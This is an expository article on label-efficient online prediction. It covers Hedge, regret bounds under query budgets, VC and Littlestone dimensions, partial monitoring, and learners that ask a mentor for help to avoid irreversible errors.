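# Label-efficient online prediction and query budgets for learners that can ask a mentor

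## Online prediction, regret and the limited right to ask

Online prediction is the branch of learning theory that studies learners that must act while they learn. Inputs arrive one at a time, the learner answers each one, and every answer counts towards its score, including the earliest. In the more familiar batch setting, a learner first studies a fixed sample of data and is then tested. Online prediction also drops the usual assumption that the data come independently from one fixed distribution. An opponent may choose the inputs, and may base those choices on what the learner has done so far.

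In classic online prediction, the learner finds out the right answer after every round. This is often impractical because the answers come from someone with limited time, such as a doctor or a content reviewer. Label-efficient prediction is the study of what a learner can still guarantee when it plays T rounds (the horizon) but may ask for the answer only B times (the query budget). Newer work puts the same limit on agents that ask a human mentor for help, with the aim of avoiding irreversible errors.

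### One round of the game

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, set out a protocol general enough for both. Each round runs roughly like this:

1. An adversary fixes an input and the right answer for it. In the safety results, the right answer is whatever the mentor's own policy does with that input.
2. The learner sees the input and decides whether to query.
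3. The learner acts.
4. The learner suffers a loss between 0 and 1. In the simplest case a right answer costs 0 and a wrong one costs 1.
5. If the learner queried, it sees the right answer. If it did not, it sees nothing, not even its own loss.

In some models, the learner receives the answer to a query before acting. A guarantee against an "adversary" (a technical term that implies no malice) is one that holds for every sequence of inputs and answers.

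No learner can promise a small total loss on those terms. If fair coin flips decide the answers, everybody is wrong about half the time. *How to Use Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1995) uses a weather forecaster to illustrate a goal that can be met. Each morning, N experts state their chance of rain, and the forecaster hears them before giving a number. Each evening, everyone gets a score. The forecaster aims to do nearly as well as whichever expert turns out to be best over the whole period. On most sequences the experts do no better than chance either, so keeping up with them is easy. The hard sequences are the ones with a pattern that a single expert has spotted, because the forecaster must notice quickly who that expert is.

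The gap between the two scores is the regret:

regret = (learner's total loss over T rounds) − (total loss of the best fixed expert over the same rounds)

The usual aim is sublinear regret, meaning regret that grows more slowly than T, so that the average per round goes to zero. A regret of √T is 100 over 10,000 rounds, or one extra error in a hundred, and 1,000 over a million rounds, or one in a thousand. With linear regret, the learner keeps making extra errors at a fixed average rate, however long it runs.

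A learner can have low regret and still perform badly if the experts it is compared with are bad. This matters for the safety results, where the comparator is the mentor, because Plaut and colleagues explicitly allow a mentor who is not optimal. Sublinear regret also concerns only the average, which is not enough when single errors are serious. A hundred extra errors in 10,000 predictions is fine for rain forecasts but would be unacceptable in surgery if each error were fatal.

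### Hedge: learning from experts when every answer is visible

A learner that always copies the expert with the best record so far can have high regret. Suppose one expert always predicts rain, another always predicts a dry day, and the weather each day is the opposite of what the learner predicts. The learner is wrong T times, while the better expert is wrong on at most half the days, so the regret is at least T/2. The same argument applies to any learner whose choices an adversary can predict. Voitovych, Block and colleagues (2026), in *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning*, attribute the problem with the strategy of copying the leader to instability, because a single label can change the choice completely.

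The standard repair is Hedge, also called exponential weights. The learner keeps a weight for each expert, starting at 1, and follows an expert drawn at random with probability proportional to its weight. When the losses come in, it updates every weight:

new weight = old weight × exp(−η × expert's loss)

The learning rate η, a positive number, sets how much a loss reduces an expert's weight. With η = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, each full mistake halves the expert's weight. Four rounds with three experts, A, B and C, might go as follows.

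| Round | Chance of following A, B, C | Losses of A, B, C | Learner's expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.57, 0.29, 0.14 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.60 |

The learner's expected total loss is 2.09 and expert A's is 1, so the regret so far is 1.09. Before round 4, A and B carry equal weight because they have made one mistake each, and the timing of a mistake doesn't affect the weight. Expert C always keeps some weight, and its share would grow again if A and B started to fail.

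The proof that this works is short, and the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives it in full. It tracks the sum of all the weights. Each round multiplies that sum by at most exp(−η × learner's expected loss + η²/2), so a learner that loses a lot drags the sum down fast. But the sum starts at N, and can never fall below the weight of the best expert, which is exp(−η × best expert's total loss). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

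expected regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/2

The first term is large when the learner adjusts too little, and the second when it adjusts too much. Setting η = √(2 ln N / T) balances them and yields a regret of at most √(2T ln N). This choice requires knowing T, but a learner that doesn't can guess a horizon and double the guess each time it runs out, which increases the regret bound by a constant factor.

A tighter analysis halves the bound, to √((T/2) ln N). For three experts and 1,000 rounds, that is about 23, or 0.023 per round. With 3,000 experts, it is about 63. The bound less than triples when the number of experts grows a thousandfold, which is why the method is useful for very large sets of candidate rules.

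No learner can improve on this in general. If fair coin flips decide every expert's losses, any learner expects to lose T/2, while the best of N experts, by luck, is expected to lose about √((T/2) ln N) less for large T and N. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues matched the upper and lower bounds in 1995, down to the leading constant, so the game with full feedback is essentially solved. But the update rule uses the losses of all N experts in every round, and a learner that sees only B labels cannot avoid regret of order T/√B. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (Russo, Celli and colleagues, 2024) uses this rate as its benchmark.

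### From experts to policy classes

The experts in the weather example are forecasters, but in the safety results they are policies, rules that assign an action to every possible input. The learner searches a known policy class for the one the mentor follows. If the class contains N policies, Hedge can treat each as an expert. However, most interesting classes are infinite, so a regret bound that depends on ln N gives no guarantee for them.

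Thresholds on the interval [0,1] are the standard example. Let the input x be the size of a spot on a scan, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Each policy has a cut-off θ and refers the patient if x is at least θ, otherwise sending them home. The class is very simple, even though it contains infinitely many policies, one for each θ.

A problem is realizable if some policy in the class is right in every round. The threshold problem is realizable if the mentor applies a fixed cut-off, and the learner can then permanently discard any policy that errs even once. With a finite number N of policies, the learner can follow the majority of those that remain. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of them, so the learner makes at most log₂ N mistakes however long the game lasts, which is 19 for a million policies. Without realizability, regret can grow like √T. The assumption is demanding, since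 it fails if the mentor slips once or also considers the patient's age, but it does not require the mentor's cut-off to be a good one.

For infinite classes two numbers take over the role of log₂ N. The letter d stands for either, depending on the setting.

The VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) of a class is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class shatters. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every possible way of labelling them, some policy in the class produces that labelling. Thresholds shatter any single point in the interior of the interval, because a cut-off can fall on either side of it. They cannot shatter two points, because no cut-off results in a referral for the smaller spot but not the larger one. So the VC dimension of thresholds is 1, and a learner that receives random, independent inputs learns them easily.

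The Littlestone dimension measures the same thing against an adversary that adapts. It is defined using binary trees with an input at each branching point, where the answer to that input decides which branch comes next. The dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree in which every path from top to bottom agrees with some policy in the class. *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020) reports Littlestone's result that this depth is exactly the number of mistakes the best possible learner can be forced to make in the realizable game. The Littlestone dimension is at least the VC dimension and at most log₂ N.

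For thresholds it is infinite. The adversary first presents x = 1/2. If the learner says "refer", the adversary declares that wrong, so the cut-off must lie above 1/2, and the next input is 3/4. If the learner now says "send home", that is wrong too, so the cut-off lies between 1/2 and 3/4, and the next input is 5/8. In every round the learner makes a mistake and the interval of possible cut-offs halves, but some cut-off always agrees with every answer given so far. If the adversary picks each half by a coin flip, even a learner that randomises makes T/2 mistakes in expectation. Regret is therefore linear in T, even though the problem is realizable and the VC dimension is 1.

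The attack needs inputs of unlimited precision. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) shows that if the adversary can only place cut-offs to within a precision τ, the depth of the tree falls to log₂(1/τ) − 1, rounded down, which is 8 for τ = 0.001. An infinite Littlestone dimension can therefore depend on unlimited precision, and much recent theoretical work looks for assumptions that rule out such precise attacks without requiring independent data.

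The most successful of these is that the inputs are smooth. The adversary still chooses a distribution for each input, and can still react to everything that has happened, but it cannot concentrate the distribution too much. *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2021) sets the limit with a number σ between 0 and 1. The probability that an input lands in any given set may be at most 1/σ times what it would be under the uniform distribution. At σ = 1 the inputs are independent uniform draws, and as σ approaches 0 the limit disappears. With σ = 0.1, the halving attack soon stops working. After ten halvings the interval of possible cut-offs has width 1/1024. The learner already knows the answer for any input outside that interval, and the next input falls inside it with probability at most 10/1024, about one per cent.

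Haghtalab and colleagues show that, up to logarithmic factors, the best possible regret is √(T × Littlestone dimension) in the worst case and √(T × VC dimension × log(1/σ)) with smooth inputs. Smooth inputs therefore make every class with finite VC dimension learnable again, including thresholds. Their bound assumes a uniform base distribution that the learner knows. In October 2026 Voitovych and colleagues gave the first computationally practical method (one call per round to a routine that fits the best policy to past data) that needs to know neither the base distribution nor σ and does not assume realizability. Its regret is of order d√(T/σ), up to logarithmic factors, which is within a factor √d of the best possible.

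The bounds are much smaller in the realizable case, which the safety results rely on. Plaut and colleagues collect two bounds for a learner that sees every answer. Against a full adversary, the learner makes at most d mistakes, where d is the Littlestone dimension. With smooth inputs, it makes at most on the order of d log T + 1/σ mistakes, where d is now the VC dimension. Plaut and colleagues note that the ordinary √T bounds would be too weak for their final theorem.

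### What counts as B queries, and when the answer comes

Papers in this area mean two different things by a budget. Plaut and colleagues use an expected budget. Their basic learner queries with probability B/T in each round, so it asks B times on average, but any single run may go over. An expected budget of B even permits a learner that asks 10B times in a tenth of its runs and never in the rest, which could be a problem for a clinic with one doctor on duty.

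Russo and colleagues work with a hard cap, a number of queries the learner may never exceed. When only queried rounds give feedback, their learner also flips coins to decide when to query, but it aims for an average somewhat below the cap and stops querying once it reaches the cap. Suppose T = 10,000 and the cap is 100. If the learner aims for an average of 100 queries, the coin flips will call for more than 100 in nearly half of its runs. If it aims for 70, they will do so in fewer than one run in a thousand. Enforcing a hard cap this way therefore adds little to ordinary regret. The cap is a more serious problem when queries are meant to prevent disasters, because a learner that has reached it cannot ask for help in the remaining rounds.

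The timing of the answer makes a bigger difference. In classic label-efficient prediction, the learner acts before it sees the label, so a query helps only in later rounds. In the safety models, the mentor answers before the learner acts, so the learner can copy the answer. Russo and colleagues also study answers that arrive before the learner acts, with human reviewers on a content platform as their example. Their oracle is stronger than a mentor because it gives the best action for that round, which may beat the best fixed expert, whereas a mentor shows only what the mentor would do.

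### Why a learner on its own cannot be safe

All the guarantees so far assume that the learner and its comparator face the same inputs, so a mistake adds at most 1 to the learner's loss and doesn't affect later inputs. This no longer holds once the learner's actions change what happens next.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives the minimal example. An agent starts in a state where it can take action a or action b. As long as it takes a, it receives a reward of 1 per round. If it ever takes b, it moves to a trap, a second state where it receives 0 forever, whatever it does. A second environment is identical except that a and b are swapped. Before its first action, the agent cannot tell which environment it is in.

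Suppose the agent takes action a first with probability p. In the original environment, it falls into the trap immediately with probability 1 − p and loses essentially all T rewards, so its regret is at least about (1 − p)T. In the swapped environment, its regret is at least about pT. These bounds add up to T, so in one of the environments the regret is at least about T/2. Neither better choices in later rounds nor a longer horizon helps. The agent could learn which environment it is in by taking a single action, but that action may trap it.

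Most of the theory of reinforcement learning, which studies agents whose actions affect their future states, avoids the problem by assumption. Some results assume that the environment has no traps, and others that the agent periodically returns to the start. A subtler approach is to measure regret only from the state the agent has already reached. An agent in a trap then looks faultless, because all its actions are equally bad. Kosoy points out that sufficiently general algorithms built to these standards eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random. That behavior is tolerable in a simulator, but a standard that permits it is a poor specification for a surgical robot.

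A mentor removes the risk in this example if the answer comes before the agent acts. The agent asks once, sees a competent mentor take the safe action, and repeats that action for the rest of the game, so B = 1 is enough for zero regret. If the answer came only after the agent had acted, the query would not help, because half the time the agent would already be in the trap. Real environments have many states, any of which might contain a trap, and an agent with a limited budget cannot ask in all of them. This is why the target in the safety results is subconstant regret, meaning total regret that goes to zero as T grows, and why the results depend on local generalization, the assumption that the mentor's answer in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one.

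## Asking at random: exponential weights with a label budget

A learner with only B labels cannot observe all the losses that Hedge needs, but it can estimate them, and Hedge also works with estimates. Helmbold and Panizza introduced this label-efficient problem in 1997 and studied the case where one expert is always right. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2005) dropped this assumption in *Minimizing regret with label-efficient prediction* and determined, up to a constant factor, the best possible regret for a fixed number of queries.

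The learner that achieves it is Hedge plus a biased coin. Each round goes as follows:

1. The learner draws an expert as in Hedge and follows it.
2. It tosses a coin that lands heads with probability B/T.
3. On heads, it queries the label, works out the loss of every expert, and multiplies each expert's weight by exp(−η × loss × T/B).
4. On tails, it leaves the weights alone.

The expected number of queries is B. With T = 10,000 and B = 100, the learner asks in about one round in a hundred and counts each mistake it sees as a hundred.

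### Why the estimates are right on average

The factor T/B is an importance weight, which makes up for the rounds the learner did not see. An expert's estimated loss in a round is loss × T/B with probability B/T, and 0 otherwise. The average of that is

(B/T) × (loss × T/B) + (1 − B/T) × 0 = loss

so the estimate is unbiased. It is also very noisy. Suppose an expert errs in 3,000 of 10,000 rounds and the learner queries each round with probability 0.01. It will see about 30 of the mistakes and estimate the total at about 3,000, but with a standard deviation of about 545.

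In this algorithm, the importance weight mostly just simplifies the proof. The coin has the same bias in every round, so multiplying all observed losses by T/B has the same effect as a larger η. The weighting becomes essential when the chance of seeing a loss changes from round to round.

The learner has to choose its query rounds at random. Suppose it asks on a fixed schedule instead, such as every hundredth round. The adversary can choose the labels in those rounds uniformly at random and make the remaining labels either all 0 or all 1. The learner can't tell from its queries which constant the adversary chose. In one of the two cases it errs on at least half of the unqueried rounds, while an expert who always predicts the right constant makes no mistakes there, so the learner has linear regret despite using its full budget. Tossing a coin in each round to decide whether to ask prevents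 this, as long as the adversary has to fix the label before that round's toss, even if it knows the result of every earlier toss.

### The regret bound

*Prediction Learning and Games*, the 2006 textbook by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, proves the bound by changing one step in the proof for Hedge. There, each round multiplied the sum of the weights by at most exp(−η × learner's expected loss + η²/2). The term η²/2 comes from the squares of the losses, which are at most 1. An estimated loss can be as large as T/B, so its square can be as large as (T/B)². But this happens only with probability B/T, so the square is at most T/B on average. The term η²/2 therefore grows by a factor of T/B. The rest of the argument survives, because the estimates equal the true losses on average, and the result is

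expected regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT²/(2B)

Setting η = √(2B ln N)/T balances the two terms and gives

expected regret ≤ T√(2 ln N / B)

When B = T, this is the ordinary Hedge bound, √(2T ln N). With fewer queries, the regret bound grows by a factor of √(T/B), so it is ten times larger for a learner that sees one label in a hundred than for one that sees them all.

With this choice of η, the learner multiplies an expert's weight by exp(−√(2 ln N / B)) each time it observes that expert make a mistake. This factor doesn't depend on the horizon T, and it is the same one Hedge would use in a game of B rounds. So the learner is in effect playing a B-round game of Hedge on the rounds it queries, and using the current weights in between. Its regret in the B-round game is at most √(2B ln N), and each queried round represents T/B rounds of the full game.

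The textbook also describes a "lazy" version, which keeps following the same expert until the next query. The same bound holds for this version if the adversary fixes the whole sequence in advance. Because it switches experts at most once per query, it is useful when switching is expensive, for example when each expert is a different supplier.

### No learner can beat this rate

Choosing when to ask more cleverly does not help in the worst case. The textbook's proof uses two experts, one who always predicts 1 and another who always predicts 0. Before the game, the adversary secretly picks a coin that favors one of the labels by a margin of 1/(4√B), then tosses it each round to set the label.

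For B = 100 the margin is 0.025, so the favored label turns up 52.5% of the time. The better expert errs in 47.5% of rounds and the other in 52.5%, so it costs the learner 0.05 per round to back the wrong one. A hundred labels are not enough to tell them apart reliably. The learner expects to see 52.5 labels of the favored kind, with a standard deviation of 5, and quite often the majority points the wrong way. The proof shows that the learner's guess is wrong with probability at least 0.28, even in the last round, when it has used all its queries. The timing of the queries makes no difference, because the tosses are independent and every label is equally informative. Multiplying the three numbers gives a regret of at least T × 0.05 × 0.28 = 0.014T, and for general B

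expected regret ≥ 0.14 T/√B

To make the bound depend on the number of experts, the adversary uses log₂ N coins, each with its own secret bias, and announces in each round which coin it is about to toss. Each of the N experts corresponds to one possible guess about the directions of all the biases. The learner now has only about B/log₂ N labels for each coin, so the adversary can hide a larger bias, of order √(log₂ N / B). Regret is then at least 0.038 T√(log₂ N / B) if N is a power of two and B is not very small compared with log₂ N.

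The upper and lower bounds on regret depend on T, B and N in the same way, but their constants are far apart. The lower bound also describes only the worst case. Castro, Hellström and van Erven show in *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* that a learner that chooses when to ask can collect far fewer labels on easier sequences.

### A million rounds with 100 experts

The table below gives the bounds for T = 1,000,000 and N = 100. Its last column uses the two-expert lower bound, which is the larger of the two lower bounds until N reaches about 10,000.

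| Queries B | The learner asks | Regret at most | Per round | No learner can guarantee less than |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | once in 10,000 rounds | 303,500 | 0.30 | 14,000 |
| 10,000 | once in 100 rounds | 30,350 | 0.030 | 1,400 |
| 1,000,000 | every round | 3,035 | 0.0030 | 140 |

Suppose the labels are binary and the best expert errs in 10% of rounds. With 10,000 queries, the learner errs in at most about 13% of rounds on average, which is nearly as good for many purposes. With a million queries, the bound is 10.3%, so the additional 990,000 labels lower it by less than three percentage points. With 100 queries, the bound is about 40%, compared with 50% for random guessing. If the best expert errs in more than 20% of rounds, the bound for 100 queries is worse than random guessing.

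The per-round bounds don't depend on T. A learner with 10,000 queries has an average regret of at most 0.03 whether it plays a million rounds or a billion, because, as the textbook puts it, B plays the part of the sample size. But the bound on total regret grows with T, reaching 30 million extra errors over a billion rounds, and no choice of η changes the order of that number.

### When a query reveals less

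So far, one label has let the learner score all N experts at once. In bandit problems, the learner sees only the loss of the expert it followed. *Understanding the Role of Feedback in Online Learning with Switching Costs* (2023) gives the best possible regret rates, up to constants, as T√(ln N / B) for full labels and T√(N/B) for bandit feedback. With 100 experts, ln N is about 4.6, so bandit feedback needs about 22 times as many queries for the same regret.

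Regret has the same dependence on B in a recent application. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (Wei, Pal and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that sends each incoming prompt to one of several language models. Most answers are never graded, because grading requires either human time or a call to a stronger model. The system represents each prompt as a vector of n numbers, and Wei and colleagues assume that the expected quality of a model's answer is a fixed linear function of that vector. They measure regret against the best model for each prompt, which is a stronger comparator than the single best expert. If a query reveals how well all the models would have done, regret is of order nT/√B, up to logarithmic factors, and no method can do better than order √n × T/√B. The gap of √n arises because the system does not know the prompts in advance. The upper bound is not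 informative until B is well above n², which is a million graded prompts if the vectors have 1,000 entries.

Wei and colleagues' system asks for grades at fixed intervals rather than at random. This is safe for two reasons. The noise in the grades is random, so no adversary controls it, and the system can request a grade for any earlier prompt, so it picks the one that adds the most information. They point out that a simpler version, which can request a grade only for the current prompt, may have linear regret, because an adversary can fill the scheduled rounds with prompts unrelated to all the others.

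### From an expected budget to a hard cap

To respect a hard cap of B, the learner lowers the probability of heads so that it aims for

B − √(2B ln(4/δ))

queries, where δ is a small number of its choice. The textbook shows that the tosses then call for more than B queries with probability at most δ/4.

With B = 10,000 and δ = 0.0001, the learner aims for 9,540 queries instead of 10,000, which raises the regret bound in the table by about 2.4%. A run hits the cap with probability at most 1 in 40,000, so even if the learner erred in every round of such a run, these runs would add at most 25 to the expected regret over a million rounds.

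It is harder to control the regret of a single run. The bound T√(2 ln N / B) is an average over the learner's random choices, and allows for large swings around that average, especially since the adversary can react to earlier choices. The textbook therefore proves a second bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner stays under the cap, and at every point in the game its regret so far is at most

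2T√(ln N / B) + 6T√(ln(4N/δ) / B)

For δ = 0.01 and B = 10,000, that is about 238,000 in the example with a million rounds, nearly eight times the bound on the average. For budgets below about 570, it exceeds T and so guarantees nothing. The proof uses several rough inequalities, so the real fluctuations are probably much smaller, but the difference between the two bounds matters to anyone who wants a guarantee for a single run.

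### How few queries are enough in the long run

For a known horizon, the average regret is at most √(2 ln N / B), so it goes to zero as long as B grows with T, however slowly. The problem is harder for a learner that plays forever and has to do well at every sufficiently late stage. The standard for such a learner is Hannan consistency, which means that the average regret goes to zero with probability one as the game continues.

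*Minimizing Regret with Label Efficient Prediction* (2004), the conference version of Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz's paper, shows that on the order of (ln T)(ln ln T)² queries in the first T rounds are enough. The textbook weakens the requirement slightly, to any number that grows faster than (ln T)(ln ln T).

The logarithm comes from dividing time into epochs of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, with the learner starting afresh in each. After T rounds there have been about log₂ T epochs. The latest epochs contain most of the rounds, and a different expert may have become the best since the earlier ones, so the learner needs new queries in every epoch. The number of queries per epoch has to grow a little faster than the logarithm of the epoch's index, so that the epochs' failure probabilities have a finite sum. With probability one, only finitely many epochs then fail, and their effect on the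 average fades. Multiplying the number of epochs by the queries in each gives slightly more than log T × log log T queries in total.

This theorem is asymptotic, and its guarantee is weak at any realistic horizon. Ignoring constants, (ln T)(ln ln T)² is about 95 queries for a million rounds, or roughly five per epoch, which is too few to find the best of 100 experts of similar quality. For a trillion rounds, the total is only about 300.

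### Any full-feedback learner can ask at random

Nothing about the coin is specific to Hedge. Plaut and colleagues turn the idea into a general reduction, and credit the 2005 paper with the original argument for a single algorithm. Take any learner that works with full feedback, and suppose its regret over T rounds is at most R(T). Toss a coin with probability B/T in every round, query on heads, and let the learner train only on the queried rounds. In all other rounds it acts on what it has learned so far, and then forgets that the round took place. The new learner makes B queries on average, and

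expected regret ≤ (T/B) × R(B)

R only needs to be concave, meaning that its growth rate never increases. The usual bounds are all concave. The proof has three steps.

1. The coin is independent of the learner's action and of the right answer. The regret on the queried rounds, multiplied by T/B, therefore equals the full regret on average.
2. The queried rounds form a complete game with full feedback. If there are K of them, the regret on them is at most R(K).
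3. K is random, with average B. Because R is concave, the average of R(K) is at most R(B).

The second step takes up most of the proof, because it must show that the original guarantee covers the adversary in the short game. With smooth inputs, for example, the queried inputs must be as spread out as the inputs in general, which they are because the coin toss does not depend on the input. If the learner used the input to decide when to ask, the queried rounds would no longer be a fair sample, and neither of the first two steps would work without changes.

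Inserting Hedge's bound √(2T ln N) gives (T/B) × √(2B ln N) = T√(2 ln N / B), the classic rate. Hedge's tighter bound, √((T/2) ln N), halves this result and lowers the regret bounds in the table to about 151,700, 15,170 and 1,517.

The gain is much larger in the realizable case. If one of the 100 experts is perfect, a learner with full feedback that follows the majority of the remaining experts makes at most log₂ 100 mistakes, so at most six. With random queries, it makes at most 6T/B mistakes on average. It detects each mistake with probability B/T, so it makes an average of T/B mistakes for each one it detects, and it can detect at most six. Over a million rounds, the bound is 60,000 mistakes with 100 queries, 600 with 10,000, and 6 with a million.

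For infinite policy classes, Plaut and colleagues obtain two bounds in the same way. Against a full adversary, regret is at most of order dT/B, where d is the Littlestone dimension. With smooth inputs, it is of order

(T/B) × (d log B + 1/σ)

where d is now the VC dimension and σ the smoothness of the inputs. For the threshold policies with d = 1, and with σ = 0.1, T = 1,000,000 and B = 10,000, that is about 1,900, leaving out the constant factor. Average regret now falls roughly like 1/B and no longer like 1/√B. A hundredfold increase in the budget reduces it by a factor of nearly 100 when B is large, compared with 10 in the general case.

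### Between the two rates

Most real problems lie somewhere between a perfect expert and the worst case. The textbook gives a bound that covers the range, of order

√(T × S × ln(NT) / B) + T ln(NT)/B

where S is the total loss of the best expert. If S is 0, only the second term is left, and regret falls like 1/B. If the best expert errs in 1% of rounds, the first term is a tenth of what it would be for S = T. The learner benefits from having a good expert even when that expert is not perfect.

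Mitra and Gopalan (2019), in *On Adaptivity in Information-constrained Online Learning*, replace S with V, the variation of the best expert's losses, which is the sum of the squared differences between those losses and their average. An expert who loses 0.4 in every round has a large total loss but no variation. They prove a regret bound of order √(V × T × ln N / B) against an adversary that fixes the losses in advance, and they show that no learner can improve the dependence on V and B. Their method predicts each expert's next loss from an average of past losses and corrects only for the prediction error.

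Their theorem, however, requires V × B/T to be at least 1,458 N² ln(NT). For 100 experts and a million rounds, that minimum is about 270 million. V is at most T/4, or 250,000, so the bound does not apply to the example at any budget. A second algorithm by Mitra and Gopalan has no such condition, but its bound depends on the variation in losses summed over all the experts, and a few erratic experts can make that sum large even if the best expert is steady.

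## When asking itself costs something: partial monitoring

With a budget of B, the first B labels are free and no more are available. In practice, a doctor or content reviewer can usually answer one more question, but somebody has to pay for the time each answer takes. The learner then has to decide how often to ask by weighing the cost of a query against the mistakes the answer would prevent. Partial monitoring, a general framework for such problems, treats asking as one more action.

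### Two matrices

A partial monitoring game consists of two tables that the learner knows in advance. For each combination of the learner's action and the adversary's outcome, the loss matrix lists the learner's loss and the feedback matrix lists the signal it sees. In each round, the adversary picks an outcome and the learner picks an action. The learner then sees only the signal, which may not reveal the outcome or the loss. Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed action.

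*Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) illustrates this with a spam filter that can find out whether an email is spam by accepting a loss of c.

| Action | Loss if spam | Loss if not spam | Signal if spam | Signal if not spam |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Say "spam" | 0 | 1 | none | none |
| Say "not spam" | 1 | 0 | none | none |
| Ask | c | c | "spam" | "not spam" |

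Full feedback and bandit feedback are both special cases of partial monitoring. Bartók (2012), in *The Role of Information in Online Learning*, gives an example that is neither. A shop sets a price for each customer and learns only whether the customer bought. If the customer does not buy, the shop bears a known, fixed loss. If the customer buys, the shop's loss is how much more the customer would have paid, which it never learns.

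In label-efficient prediction the learner guesses in every round, even when it asks, whereas in the spam game a learner that asks makes no guess. It therefore has four actions, because it can make either of the two guesses with or without a query, and a query adds c to the loss of the guess. If the learner tosses a fair coin for its guess whenever it asks, its average loss in those rounds is 1/2 + c whatever the outcome. So label-efficient prediction with a loss of c per query is much like the spam game with a loss of 1/2 + c for asking. The experts here are the two constant guesses. With N experts, an outcome has to specify which of them are wrong in that round, so the matrices need up to 2^N columns, but the structure is the same.

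### How often to ask at a given price

Let c be the price of a query measured in mistakes, so that at c = 0.1 ten queries cost as much as one mistake. The label-efficient forecaster, which asks at random B times on average, then has a total regret, including what it pays for queries, of at most

cB + T√(2 ln N / B)

The first term grows with B and the second shrinks. Setting the derivative with respect to B to zero gives

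B = (T² ln N / (2c²))^(1/3)

At this B the second term is exactly twice the first, so the total is 3cB, which equals

3 × (c T² ln N / 2)^(1/3)

When each query adds a fixed amount to the loss, regret therefore grows like T^(2/3). If the horizon becomes a thousand times longer, the average regret per round falls to a tenth of its previous value, whereas it would fall to about a thirtieth if regret grew like √T.

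For T = 1,000,000 and N = 100, the best B moves with the price as follows.

| Price c | Best B | Paid for queries | Regret from mistakes, at most | Total regret, at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 284,500 | 2,845 | 5,690 | 8,535 |
| 0.1 | 61,290 | 6,129 | 12,260 | 18,390 |
| 1 | 13,205 | 13,205 | 26,410 | 39,615 |
| 10 | 2,845 | 28,450 | 56,900 | 85,350 |
| 100 | 613 | 61,290 | 122,600 | 183,900 |

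When the price rises eightfold, the best B falls to a quarter of its value and the regret bound doubles. Below a price of about 0.0015, the formula gives a B of more than a million, so the learner should ask in every round. Asking twice as often as is optimal raises the bound by 14%, and asking half as often raises it by 11%, so a rough estimate of the price is enough.

For a learner that fixes its budget B in advance, no choice of B improves the worst-case rate of T^(2/3). The lower bound on regret in label-efficient prediction, 0.14T/√B, has the same form as the upper bound, so adding cB for the queries and minimizing over B also gives T^(2/3), with a smaller constant. At c = 1 and a million rounds, no such learner can guarantee a total below about 5,100.

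On easier sequences the same calculation gives better rates. If one of the 100 experts is perfect, the learner makes at most 6T/B mistakes. Adding a loss of c for each query gives cB + 6T/B, whose minimum is 2√(6cT). With a million rounds and c = 1, that is about 4,900, reached with about 2,450 queries. Mitra and Gopalan's label-efficient bound depends on the variation V of the best expert's losses and has √(VT) in place of the usual T, so the calculation suggests a regret of order (VT)^(1/3). They prove this rate, up to logarithmic factors, for games in which one action reveals everything but adds to the learner's loss. With V = 1,000 and a million rounds, the rate gives about 1,000, compared with the usual 10,000, leaving out constants and logarithms.

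### Four classes of games

The spam game is very sensitive to the price of asking.

| Version of the spam game | Class | Regret grows like | For T = 1,000,000, without constants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asking is free (c = 0) | trivial | 0 | 0 |
| 0 < c ≤ 1/2 | easy | T^(1/2) | 1,000 |
| c > 1/2 | hard | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| The learner cannot ask | hopeless | T | 1,000,000 |

Surprisingly, every game with finitely many actions and outcomes provably belongs to one of these four classes. For instance, no finite game has a best possible regret that grows like T^(3/5).

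The threshold of 1/2 comes from comparing the average loss per round of three fixed actions. If q is the share of spam among the emails, always saying "spam" has a loss of 1 − q, always saying "not spam" has a loss of q, and always asking has a loss of c. With c = 0.3, asking is the best fixed action when q is between 0.3 and 0.7. With c = 0.8, it is never the best, because whatever q is, at least one of the two guesses has an average loss of 0.5 or less.

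Call two actions neighbors if they tie for best at some boundary, with one of them best on either side. To find the best action, the learner has to be able to compare neighbors. A game is globally observable if the learner can work out the difference in loss between any two neighbors from the signals of some set of actions, however expensive those actions are. It is locally observable if the signals of the two neighbors themselves are enough. (An action that ties with both of them wherever they tie may also help.)

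With c = 0.3, asking is a neighbor of each guess, but the two guesses are not neighbors. Every neighboring pair therefore includes asking, which reveals the outcome, so the game is locally observable. With c = 0.8, the two guesses are neighbors and tie at q = 0.5. Neither guess produces a signal, so the learner can compare them only by asking, which has an expected loss 0.3 higher than either guess at that point. The game is therefore globally but not locally observable. If the learner cannot ask, the game is neither globally nor locally observable. At exactly c = 0.5, asking ties with both guesses at q = 0.5, so the learner may use it to compare them, and the game is still easy.

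Formally, the learner needs a function v of the action and its signal. For every outcome, the sum of v over all actions must equal the loss of one neighbor minus the loss of the other. To compare "spam" with "not spam", v is −1 if asking reveals spam, +1 if asking reveals a genuine email, and 0 for the two guesses. Local observability also requires v to be zero for all actions outside the comparison. Dividing v by the probability of the chosen action gives an unbiased estimate of the loss difference, the same importance weighting the label-efficient forecaster uses.

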